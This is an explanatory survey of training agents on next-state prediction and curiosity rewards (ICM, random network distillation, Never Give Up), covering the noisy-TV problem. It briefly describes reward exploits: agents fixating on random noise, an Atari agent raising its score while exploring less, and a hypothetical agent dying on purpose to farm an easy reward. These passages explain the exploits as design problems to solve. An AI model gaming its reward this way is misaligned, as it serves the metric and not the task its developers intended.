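# Next-State Prediction as a Training Signal for Policies When Rewards Are Sparse or Absent

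## What does it mean to train a policy on prediction instead of reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical scores called rewards. The agent may be a program that plays video games, a robot controller, or a language model that operates a computer. For many tasks, good rewards are hard to design. But every action also has consequences that the agent can observe even if nobody scores them, such as a change on the screen or an error message in the terminal. An agent can learn to predict these consequences, and researchers have used the predictions and their errors to train behaviour, either in place of rewards or alongside them. The idea goes back at least to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity in the early 1990s.

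### States, actions and rewards

At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a next state $s_{t+1}$, which may depend partly on chance. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action in the current state. In practice, the agent often sees only part of the state, such as a camera image or the latest terminal output, so it can learn to predict the next observation instead of the full next state.

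Where there are rewards, training aims at a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formula:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$ (Yuan numbers it $t+1$), and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy $\pi$, and a critic is a network that learns to estimate $V^\pi$.

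In the common case where the only reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 for failure, and $\gamma = 1$, the value of a state is the probability of eventually succeeding from it, as *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. If an agent must clean a plate and put it in a cabinet, a good critic gives a higher value once the plate is clean and a lower one if the agent puts it away dirty. The change in value across a step can therefore score that action long before the final reward arrives. But the critic learns these values from returns, so it needs some successes to learn from.

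How often successes occur depends on the task reward, which is the score that comes from outside the agent. A dense task reward arrives at nearly every step. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives as examples the running score of an Atari game and the distance between a robot arm and the object it is reaching for. A sparse task reward is almost always zero. In the paper's navigation task, built on the shooting game Doom, the agent gets +1 for finding a vest somewhere in nine connected rooms and nothing for anything else. The shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps.

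Sometimes there is no task reward at all. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a language-model agent that fills in a form on a website. The form may appear to go through, but the site doesn't show whether each field was correct.

When rewards are sparse, a designer can write a dense reward by hand, but Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) call this "a notoriously challenging engineering problem" that recurs with every new environment, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a robot's reward might have to cover success, execution time, energy use and safety. The designer then has to decide how to weigh these against each other, such as how much more energy the robot should use to finish a second sooner.

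### Why a rare reward teaches so little

Suppose a lock has 20 positions, with two choices at each. The right choice leads to the next position, the wrong one ends the attempt, and the only reward is 1 for getting through all 20. An agent that chooses at random opens the lock with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576. After a million attempts, there is still a 39 per cent chance that it has never succeeded. Each extra position doubles the expected number of attempts, which is why the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a "combination lock" like this to show that random exploration can fail exponentially badly.

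Reward gives the agent no information to learn from until its first success. A basic policy-gradient update changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it, so if every return is zero, every update is zero too. (A freshly initialised critic adds some noise to the updates, but no information.) An attempt that gets 19 choices right scores zero, the same as one that fails at once. So over its million attempts at the lock, the agent gets no better until it happens to open it.

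Experiments show the same thing. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) reports tests on a noisy version of the lock, in which actions have the opposite effect a tenth of the time and random bits are added to the observations. On longer locks, PPO, a standard reward-driven algorithm, never collected the reward. PPO with a novelty bonus computed by random network distillation (RND) collected it, but only after many attempts.

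*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) argues that a chain of states nearly identical to the lock is very representative of sparse-reward problems, and compares its returns at the start of training to those of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for hard exploration. That seems right for agents that start with no knowledge, but less so for language models, which start with a good deal. An agent that already makes each choice correctly nine times in ten opens the lock in 12 per cent of attempts, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so for that agent the reward is merely infrequent.

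Training on reward wastes much of a policy's experience when attempts rarely succeed. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, and one of the starting models often succeeded in fewer than 15 per cent of attempts. The baseline algorithm, GRPO, runs 16 attempts at the same task and reinforces the actions in those that scored above the group's average. If all 16 fail, they score the same and there is nothing to reinforce. With a success rate of 5 per cent, that would happen to 44 per cent of groups.

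Yet the states in the failed attempts on the lock do contain information. An agent that can see which position it has reached, and remembers which choices ended an attempt, learns the right choice at one new position from every failure. It therefore needs at most 21 attempts, compared with about a million for random trial. This works only because the lock's states show how far the agent has progressed. If the lock were a keypad that gave no feedback until the twentieth press, the intermediate states would reveal nothing about which presses were right, and learning to predict them would not help. Any method that trains on next states instead of a task reward needs states that vary with things that matter for the task.

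### Prediction error

A world model is a learned model that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Usually it outputs a probability distribution, $p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's weights, and training adjusts the weights so that the transitions that really occurred become more probable. The prediction error at step $t$ is then

$$e_t = -\log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

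which is zero if the model was certain of what happened and grows without limit as the outcome becomes less probable under the model. Other models output a single guess $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, and for those the usual error is the squared distance $\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$. The two are closer than they look. As Burda and colleagues point out, squared distance is what the logarithm gives, up to a constant and a scale, when the predicted distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width.

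On the lock, a new world model might give equal probability to "next position" and "attempt over" for each choice. Its error is then $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$, whichever happens. Once it has learned a position well enough to put 99 per cent on the outcome that occurs, the error there is about 0.01. This error is available at every step, on failed attempts as much as on successful ones, and nobody had to design it for the task. However, it does not measure whether the outcome was good, and the methods that train a policy on prediction differ mainly in how they deal with that.

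### Three ways to train a policy on prediction

One way is to reward the agent for actions whose outcomes the world model mispredicted:

$$r_t = -\log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = e_t.$$

This is the basic form of curiosity reward. It is intrinsic because the agent computes it from its own experience, with no information about the task. Pathak and colleagues use separate weights for the policy and the world model, and train the two with opposing objectives. The world model is trained to reduce its prediction error on what the agent has just done, while the policy is trained to seek transitions where that error is still high. As the model learns a transition, the reward for repeating it shrinks and the policy moves on. On the lock, the agent comes to receive almost no reward for reaching familiar positions and the most for reaching the newest one, which encourages it to advance without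 any task reward. They also allow the curiosity reward to be added to a task reward where one exists.

Surprise minimisation flips the sign. The agent gets a higher reward for reaching states that its model finds probable:

$$r_t = \log p_\theta(s_{t+1}).$$

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) proposed this version in *SMiRL*. After listing earlier work on novelty-seeking agents, they write, "We do the opposite." They reason that in an unstable world, novelty occurs without being sought, and keeping things orderly takes skill. Their model is a predictor only in a looser sense than a world model is. It estimates how often the agent has been in each kind of state, is fitted to the states visited so far, and does not take the action as an input.

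*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) removes that difference by using one such model for both rewards, so that only the sign changes. In a maze where nothing moved by itself, the agent that maximised surprise reached the goal and the one that minimised it stood still. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimiser learned to catch them, which makes the scene more predictable, and the maximiser caught none. Neither sign seems likely to be right in general. On the lock, minimising surprise would probably be useless, because failing at the first choice every time and staying in the same dead end is about as predictable as possible.

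Although these two approaches are opposed, both change only one part of reinforcement learning, the source of each action's score. The scores still add up to a return, and a critic can still estimate that return.

The remaining approach does away with the score. An observation-prediction loss trains the policy's own network to predict what follows an action:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

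The formula looks like ordinary world-model training, and it is. What matters is the $\theta$, which here stands for the same weights that produce the actions. A language model makes this natural, since states and actions are both text and one network can continue the text with either. Zhu puts it in terms of probability. The joint probability of an action and its outcome splits into two factors, one for choosing the action and one for what the action leads to:

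$$p(a_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

(Zhu's version conditions on the whole history and on the task.) The observation-prediction loss trains only the second factor. Suppose an agent booking a flight enters an invalid date and the page returns an error message, an example from Zhang and colleagues. The loss makes the network better at predicting that message. It doesn't mark entering the date as a mistake, and a correct date followed by a confirmation page would contribute the same kind of term.

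Behaviour can therefore change only as a side effect, through the weights that the policy and the predictor share. If the predictor were a separate network, the same training would leave the policy unchanged. Shrivastava and colleagues call the intended effect "representation shaping", by which they mean that a network that has learned which outputs follow which commands should also be better at choosing which commands to try. That is plausible, but the argument is weaker than the one for training on reward. A policy-gradient step is designed to increase the return, even if the reward is poorly chosen, whereas no part of the observation-prediction loss is designed to improve actions.

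Next-state prediction doesn't indicate which actions are good, which may be why researchers usually pair it with a signal that does. Zhang and colleagues use no reward, but they follow the prediction stage with imitation of expert demonstrations, so they still need a source of demonstrations. Shrivastava and colleagues mostly add the prediction loss to GRPO, which uses a task reward.

Training on prediction can also involve a reward. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which the model receives an action already taken, writes out a prediction of the next observation, and earns a reward for how closely the prediction matches the actual observation. The action is part of the input and isn't scored, so any change in what the agent does must again come through shared weights.

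### The world model as a simulator

The best-known use of world models in reinforcement learning is instead to stand in for the environment. The model predicts the states that would follow from the policy's actions, and the policy trains on these imagined rollouts, as in the Dreamer family of agents. This is often valuable because real interaction can be slow, expensive or dangerous. But as Zhu notes, the imagined rollouts "must also provide a reward signal", which may come from a learned reward predictor or from a separate evaluator, such as a model that judges from images whether the task is done. The policy is usually still maximising a task reward, and prediction changes only where its experience comes from.

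Gao and colleagues illustrate why a method that predicts observations still needs a source of reward. In a text-based household game, opening a cabinet may produce a long list of objects unrelated to the goal, while heating a mug may produce one short line and satisfy the condition the whole task depends on. No measure of how much the text changed would rank these actions correctly. Their method uses a world model to predict the next observation for several candidate actions, then uses a critic trained on real successes and failures to estimate the value of each predicted result.

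In a preliminary test on 274 games, the agent succeeded in 56.9 per cent when it chose by majority vote among four sampled actions, and in 66.4 per cent when it chose the action whose predicted outcome the critic valued most. Using the true outcomes instead raised the success rate to 70.4 per cent, so the predictions kept most of the benefit. The critic ranked the outcomes, and its values came ultimately from the task reward.

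A simulator alone would not open the lock, either. A world model trained only on the first few positions has no basis for generating a rollout that reaches the twentieth, and a reward predictor trained only on zeros will predict zero everywhere. The agent would therefore learn as little from a million simulated attempts as from a million real ones.

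## How is prediction error turned into a reward?

An agent learns nothing from a simulated lock about positions its world model has never seen, so it needs a reason to visit them. A curiosity reward provides that reason by rewarding the agent where the model's predictions are wrong. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding a controller, now called a policy, whenever the world model's prediction did not match reality. Once the model had learned to predict a situation, the controller would become what Schmidhuber called "bored" with it. His first implementation used an estimate of the error instead of the measured error. An extra output of the world model learned to produce this estimate, and the controller learned to choose actions that raised it.

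In a second paper, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, replaced error with improvement. He had two reasons. An agent paid for raw error will keep returning to anything random, and he also wanted the agent to learn the easy parts of its environment before the hard ones. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the two rewards side by side, and in simplified notation they are

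$$r_t = e_t^{\text{before}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_t = e_t^{\text{before}} - e_t^{\text{after}}.$$

Here $e_t^{\text{before}}$ is the model's error on the transition the agent has just made, and $e_t^{\text{after}}$ is its error on the same transition after one training step on it. This is a simplified version of the improvement reward. Schmidhuber trained a separate "confidence" network to estimate how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation, and rewarded the agent for changes in that estimate. In a 100-state environment where only some reactions were random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

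Even so, most later deep-learning work went back to raw error, largely for practical reasons. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

### The algorithm, step by step

With raw error as the reward, each step of training goes as follows.

1. **Act.** The policy chooses an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.
2. **Predict.** The world model takes $s_t$ and $a_t$ and outputs a predicted next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$.
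3. **Observe.** The environment moves to the actual next state $s_{t+1}$.
4. **Compute the error.** This is usually the squared distance $e_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$.
5. **Pay it as reward.** The agent receives $r_t = e_t$, plus any task reward.
6. **Update the model,** so that its error on this transition falls.
7. **Update the policy,** so that actions followed by high returns become more probable.

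The prediction error for a transition must be computed before the model trains on it, because afterward the error will be too low to reflect how surprising the transition was. In practice, the updates happen in batches. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), Stadie, Levine and Abbeel applied the method to Atari games and retrained their world model once every 50,000 observations.

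The policy maximises the sum of future prediction errors, not just the next one. An agent can therefore learn to walk down a familiar corridor, where each step gives almost no reward, to reach a room that its model predicts badly. This distinguishes a curiosity reward from merely adding randomness to the agent's actions.

### A reward that uses itself up

Suppose the world model's prediction error for going through a certain door is 1 the first time and halves each time after that. The agent's rewards for using the door are then 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If a nearby staircase would give a reward of 0.4, it becomes the better choice after two trips through the door, because a third trip would give only 0.25.

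A real agent would switch a bit later, since it finds out that a reward has fallen only by collecting the smaller amount. Suppose its estimate of the door's reward starts at 1 and moves halfway towards each reward it receives. The estimate is 1 after the first visit, then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.31, so it first drops below 0.4 after the fourth visit. If the model learns very fast, the reward may be gone before the policy has responded to it. Stadie and colleagues remark that a model that converges quickly is no use for exploration bonuses.

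The improvement reward for the same door would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, half the raw error each time. Among transitions whose errors all halve like this, the choice between the two rewards makes no difference. But suppose a transition's error starts at 1 and falls by only 1 per cent per visit. The raw-error reward is 1 on the first visit and still about 0.5 after 69 more, whereas the improvement reward is only 0.01 even at the start. An agent rewarded for improvement would leave this transition until it had little left to learn from the easier ones, as Schmidhuber intended. If the agent were rewarded for raw error instead, it would stay for a long time, and it might never leave if the outcome were random.

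### Why errors in raw pixels work badly

So far the error has been a single number that falls as the model learns. When the state is an image, the obvious way to compute it is to predict every pixel of the next frame and add up the squared errors. But this gives each pixel the same weight, whatever it depicts.

When the reward is the sum of squared pixel errors, an agent can earn more by watching irrelevant motion than by finding something useful. "Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" (Pathak et al.) uses game images shrunk to 42 by 42 grey pixels, or 1,764 in all. Suppose each pixel ranges from 0 to 1 and a key appears that fills nine of them. If the model gets all nine completely wrong, the key adds 9 to the error. If a tree with leaves moving in the wind covers 500 pixels in the background, and the model is off by 0.2 on each, the tree adds $500 \times 0.04 = 20$.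 The agent then gets more than twice as much reward for looking at the tree as for finding the key. The error on the key will fall as the model learns, but the error on the leaves probably won't, because predicting them would require a model of the breeze.

The example of the leaves comes from Pathak and colleagues. They add that even if a network could predict pixels well, it is unclear whether pixel prediction is the right training objective.

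Stadie and colleagues encountered the same problem in a different form. Their model of raw Atari frames gave nearly equal bonuses at most time steps, which gave the agent little reason to prefer one place to another. So they measured the error in a learned encoding instead. They used 250,000 frames to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and is trained to rebuild the image from them. A second network predicted the next encoded frame from the current one and the action. The error was the distance between the predicted and actual encodings.

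The bonus worked as intended in the game Bowling. Without it, the policy settled into knocking down six pins per frame. Once the bonus was added, the world model soon learned to predict that outcome, and the agent then earned more by releasing the ball from other points. The bonus failed in Q\*bert, where the background changes colour after the first level. The model could not adapt quickly, and nearly every state again received about the same bonus. An autoencoder has to rebuild the whole image, so its encoding presumably has to record the background colour, even though the colour doesn't affect play.

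### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The encoding should leave out whatever doesn't matter to the agent. Pathak and colleagues sorted the things that can change an agent's observations into those it controls, those it can't control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and those it neither controls nor is affected by, such as moving leaves. They wanted features that respond to the first two kinds but not the third. Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), tries to learn such features by training a network to infer which action the agent took.

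ICM starts with an encoder $\psi$, which turns each state $s_t$ into a feature vector $z_t = \psi(s_t)$. In the ICM experiments, a state was the current frame plus the three before it, 7,056 numbers in all, which the encoder reduced to 288.

An inverse model then receives the features from before and after an action, and guesses the action:

$$\hat{a}_t = g(z_t, z_{t+1}), \qquad L_I = -\log p(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1}).$$

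The loss $L_I$, written here for a fixed set of actions, is small when the inverse model gives high probability to the action the agent took. The Doom task had four actions: move forward, move left, move right and do nothing. If the agent moves left, the walls shift to the right on the screen. The network needs the positions of the walls in each frame to distinguish this action from the other three, so training on $L_I$ pushes the encoder to record them rather than the positions of the leaves, which would not help identify the action.

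Alongside it, a forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), \qquad L_F = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

This is the world model in the usual sense, except that it predicts features and not images. The curiosity reward is its error multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$:

$$r_t^{i} = \frac{\eta}{2} \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

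The agent trains all of these together with its policy, by minimising

$$-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + (1-w)\, L_I + w\, L_F.$$

The first term is negative because the policy is trained to maximize the reward. Pathak and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.2$, so the inverse loss counted four times as much as the forward loss. The policy network processes the screen with its own weights, and ICM's features are used only to compute the reward.

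If the encoder mapped every frame to the same vector, the forward model could predict that vector perfectly, and the curiosity reward would vanish. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) explains that in ICM only the inverse loss trains the encoder, while the forward loss treats the next features as a fixed target. Making the features easier to predict therefore doesn't reduce the encoder's loss. The inverse loss alone would also rule out the constant vector, since two identical vectors contain no information about the action taken between them. *Sensorimotor World Models* relies on this to train the encoder on both losses at once.

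### What ICM's features keep and discard

Pathak and colleagues argue that the encoder has no incentive to record things that neither affect the agent nor depend on it. That seems right, but the inverse loss doesn't penalize recording them either, so some information about the leaves could still remain in the encoder's output.

A more serious problem is that the inverse loss can leave out things that good features should include. For example, a car driven by someone else is usually no help in guessing which action the agent just took, so the loss gives little reason to include it. Burda and colleagues mention this potential weakness in their large-scale study, where they note that the features may miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. These can include delayed effects of the agent's own actions, because the inverse model compares one state with the next. If a switch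 opens a gate ten seconds later in another part of the map, seeing the gate open doesn't help the model guess the action taken just before it.

Burda and colleagues compare feature spaces on three properties. Features should be compact (few dimensions and no irrelevant detail), sufficient (containing everything important), and stable (unchanged during training). If the encoder changes, the forward model's target changes too, so the error on a familiar transition can rise even though nothing new has happened in the environment.

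| Feature space | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics, as in ICM | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Fixed random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |

(A variational autoencoder is a probabilistic variant of the autoencoder that Stadie and colleagues used.) None of the four is certain to have all three properties. Pixels did badly in every environment that Burda and colleagues tried, which suggests that compactness matters a great deal. The fixed random network did surprisingly well. This encoder's weights keep their random starting values, and a forward model learns to predict its output for the next frame.

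Researchers have continued to try other spaces for measuring error. Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, built a world model from many small recurrent modules. Some modules represent the current state while others predict the next one, and the reward is the gap between the prediction and what follows. Bhaskara and Wang classify ICM as an instance of Schmidhuber's raw-error reward, computed in learned features, and this design could be classified the same way. People no longer have to write a reward for each task, but they still have to choose the space in which to measure error, and the Q\*bert result suggests that a poor choice can make the reward useless.

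### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took the random network further and dropped the forward model altogether. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and turns an observation $x$ into a vector. The predictor network $\hat{f}$ sees the same observation and learns to output the same vector. The reward is the predictor's error:

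$$r_t^{i} = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

The target's output is arbitrary but fixed for each observation, and the predictor gets better at matching it for observations like those it has trained on. A large error therefore suggests that the agent has seen few similar observations. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested this on images of handwritten digits. The predictor trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, with the total number of images held constant. Its error on new images of that other digit was lower when the training set contained more examples of it.

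In one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. The largest jump came when it first interacted with a torch.

RND's formula includes neither an action nor a next state. RND has no model of dynamics, so its reward reflects only how unfamiliar the agent's current state is, not whether an action had a surprising result. If a button unexpectedly sent the agent back to the room where it started, a world model would make a large prediction error, and ICM would give a large reward. RND would give almost none, because the agent has seen the starting room many times. Strictly speaking, then, RND does not train on next-state prediction. This section includes it because it also turns a prediction error into a reward, and because researchers have commonly used it when they want curiosity without having to train a world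 model.

RND does not predict dynamics because prediction error can have several causes. The RND paper lists four: too little experience of similar cases, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict the outcome, and training that fails to find a good fit. Only the lack of experience is a good reason to explore. RND avoids randomness because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation, and it avoids the problem of an inadequate model because the designer can make the predictor large enough to represent the target network.

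If the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible input, the bonus would disappear even in places the agent had never been. Burda and colleagues report that ordinary training did not generalise that far in the digit test, but the test was small. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the RND signal does fade over time for about this reason. It also found that RND depends on how the random network is initialised, which makes sense because a bad target is never corrected. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonuses more consistent.

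### Never Give Up

Even when a novelty reward fades correctly, because the agent has seen a place many times, the fading can limit exploration. A well-known room may have a door that the agent has never opened, and once the room stops giving reward, the agent has no incentive to go back and try it. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by measuring novelty on two timescales and multiplying the results.

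The faster measure covers only the current episode. The agent keeps a memory of the states it has visited since the episode began, and wipes it when the next one starts. If $n$ is the number of times it has been in a state like the present one, the episodic reward is roughly

$$r_t^{\text{episodic}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The fourth visit to a state earns about half as much reward as the first. The agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't count visits directly. Instead, it compares the features of the current observation with the nearest ones in memory and adds up the similarities. The features come from an inverse model like ICM's, so changes the agent can't influence should not count as new states. The similarity measure is so strict that a state at the typical distance of a near neighbour counts as only about a thousandth of a visit.

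The slower measure is RND, which accumulates over the whole of training. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues turn its error into a factor $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_t = 1 + \frac{\text{err}(x_t) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r_t^{i} = r_t^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the RND error. An observation with an average error has $\alpha_t = 1$, and one that is two standard deviations above average has $\alpha_t = 3$. The second formula then keeps the factor between 1 and 5. On a fourth visit, the agent would earn about 0.5 in an ordinary place and about 1.5 in a place with $\alpha_t = 3$.

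The lower limit is the important part. However familiar a state becomes over months of play, the factor never falls below 1, so the first visit in each new episode still earns the full episodic reward. The well-known room goes on paying once per episode, and the agent keeps passing through it and getting chances at the door. (A later Atari paper, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), writes $\alpha_t$ without the added 1. By that formula, RND raises the reward only when the error is more than one standard deviation above average.)

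### Mixing curiosity with the task reward

Where a task reward exists, the usual approach is to add the two together:

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}.$$

Here $r_t^{e}$ is the extrinsic (task) reward, $r_t^{i}$ is the curiosity reward, and $\beta$ is the mixing weight. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning. As $\beta$ grows, the agent gives up more task reward to seek novelty.

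In the Doom task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for finding a vest that is 350 steps away, and an episode ends when it finds the vest or after 2,100 steps. Suppose the curiosity reward averages 0.01 per step before it is multiplied by $\beta$, with no discounting. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that goes straight to the vest collects $1 + 3.5 = 4.5$, while one that wanders until time runs out collects 21, so avoiding the vest is the better policy. With $\beta = 0.01$, the totals are 1.035 and 0.21, so going straight to the vest is better. The two totals are equal at about $\beta = 0.057$.

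But this applies only once the agent can find the vest. Until then $r_t^{e}$ is always zero, so the curiosity reward is the only one, and multiplying it by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. So $\beta$ does little to guide the early search and matters mainly after the first success. A suitable value also depends on the scale of the curiosity reward, which differs between environments and changes during training, so many implementations normalise that reward.

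If the curiosity reward fades as the model learns, the mixture turns back into the task reward. Yuan counts this fading as a drawback because exploration stops, but the agent then ends up optimising the task. Stadie and colleagues divided each error by the largest one seen so far and by a quantity proportional to the time elapsed, so the bonus would shrink even if the model stopped improving. As a result, a room discovered late in training yields a smaller bonus than it would have early on, for the same error.

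A single sum also treats the end of an episode in the same way for both rewards, which the RND authors thought was a mistake. Suppose an agent is attempting a dangerous jump towards a secret room. If its curiosity return stops at "game over", dying costs it all future novelty, and it may become too cautious to try. It would make more sense to let the curiosity return carry on into the next game, since there will still be new things to find. Doing the same for the task reward would be risky, because an agent could pick up an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. They therefore trained the critic to estimate two values separately, with separate discount factors if needed, and added them:

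$$V = V_E + V_I.$$

Never Give Up's curiosity reward is designed not to fade, so an agent with a fixed positive $\beta$ would keep exploring forever. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore train a single network to learn a family of policies, each with its own $\beta$, from zero up to a maximum. The exploratory policies gather experience that the others can learn from. The policy with $\beta = 0$ learns to maximise the task reward alone, and the agent uses it to perform the task.

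## Why does randomness mislead a curious agent, and can it be fixed?

A curiosity reward is supposed to fade as the world model learns, but when outcomes are partly random, some prediction error remains however long the model trains, and the agent keeps collecting reward for it. Researchers have proposed several remedies since Schmidhuber pointed this out in 1991. Most work in tests designed to show the problem, but each has a drawback, and some do much worse in other researchers' tests.

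### Reducible and irreducible error

Let $m$ be the average of the next states that could follow action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The expected squared error of a prediction $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert s_{t+1} - m \rVert^2}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\lVert m - \hat{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2}_{\text{reducible}}$$

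The cross term from squaring vanishes because the outcomes differ from $m$ by zero on average. The irreducible part measures how much the outcomes vary, and no model can lower it. The reducible part is the distance between the model's prediction and the best possible one. Many papers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A good curiosity reward would depend only on the reducible error, but an agent that compares its prediction with what happened can measure only the total error.

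Suppose pressing a button flips a fair coin, and the screen shows 0 or 1. If the model predicts $p$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 = 0.25 + (p - 0.5)^2.$$

The best prediction for each coin flip is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 forever. The error for the door in the previous section starts at 1 and halves with each visit, so after three visits the door's reward is 0.125, half the coin's. If the agent also counts future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99, flipping the coin forever is worth $0.25 / (1 - 0.99) = 25$, while all visits to the door together are worth less than 2. The agent would therefore earn more by staying with the coin than by finding twelve new doors.

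Squared error adds up over the many pixels of a real screen, so a display of 200 independent coins would give a reward of 50 per step. Measuring error as $-\log p$ doesn't help either, since each coin flip then gives a reward of 0.69. Burda and colleagues note that even a perfect model leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, so the agent looks for the transitions with the most entropy.

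They add that an inadequate model or a partial view of the state can have the same effect as true randomness. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, give the example of a robot arm that picks up a bunch of keys. Physics determines where each key ends up, but this is so hard to predict that the robot could keep playing with the keys and ignore everything else.

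Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, therefore divide the reducible part of the error again, into bias and variance. Bias is the error that this kind of model makes however much data it sees, and variance is the error it makes because it has seen too little. They argue that a curious agent should seek only the variance, and the error on the keys would be mostly bias.

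### The noisy-TV test

The usual illustration of this problem is a television showing random pictures, which a curious agent would watch forever. Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their experiments on games, so they set up a test of it in a nine-room maze made with the Unity game engine. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and got a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It never found the goal in any trial with the task reward alone, but it typically learned to reach the goal every time when a curiosity reward was added.

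They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The agent learned drastically more slowly, both with ICM's inverse-dynamics features and with features from a fixed random network. With enough training, however, the agents "sometimes converge" to reaching the goal consistently.

The task reward may well explain the recovery. An agent that still reaches the goal occasionally can also learn from that reward, and its critic can learn to assign value to the route. An agent trained on prediction error alone would have no such incentive to leave the television, which never becomes less rewarding.

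Games can also contain such traps by accident. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found one in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player drives around a maze robbing banks and avoiding the police. The banks move to random places when the player leaves the maze and returns. An agent trained only on ICM's curiosity reward kept leaving and returning, dropping dynamite whose explosions it couldn't time. The share of the maze it covered fell sharply, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

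### Why a television with a remote control is harder

ICM's encoder can ignore a television that changes by itself, just as it can ignore moving leaves. But if one of the agent's actions changes the channel, a new picture is the clearest sign that the agent took that action. Training then pushes the encoder to record what is on the screen, which the forward model fails to predict.

The agent also finds this kind of noise more easily. It must walk to a flickering wall and keep looking at it, whereas in many of the later tests it can produce noise from anywhere with one action. An agent acting at random would discover that action within its first few steps.

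Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested whether randomness misleads curious agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Agents using ICM or RND explored better than agents rewarded for errors in raw pixels when the action was absent, but did badly once it was available. RND's target is fixed for each image, so a small set of photographs would soon become familiar, but a very large set stays novel for a long time.

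### Rewarding improvement

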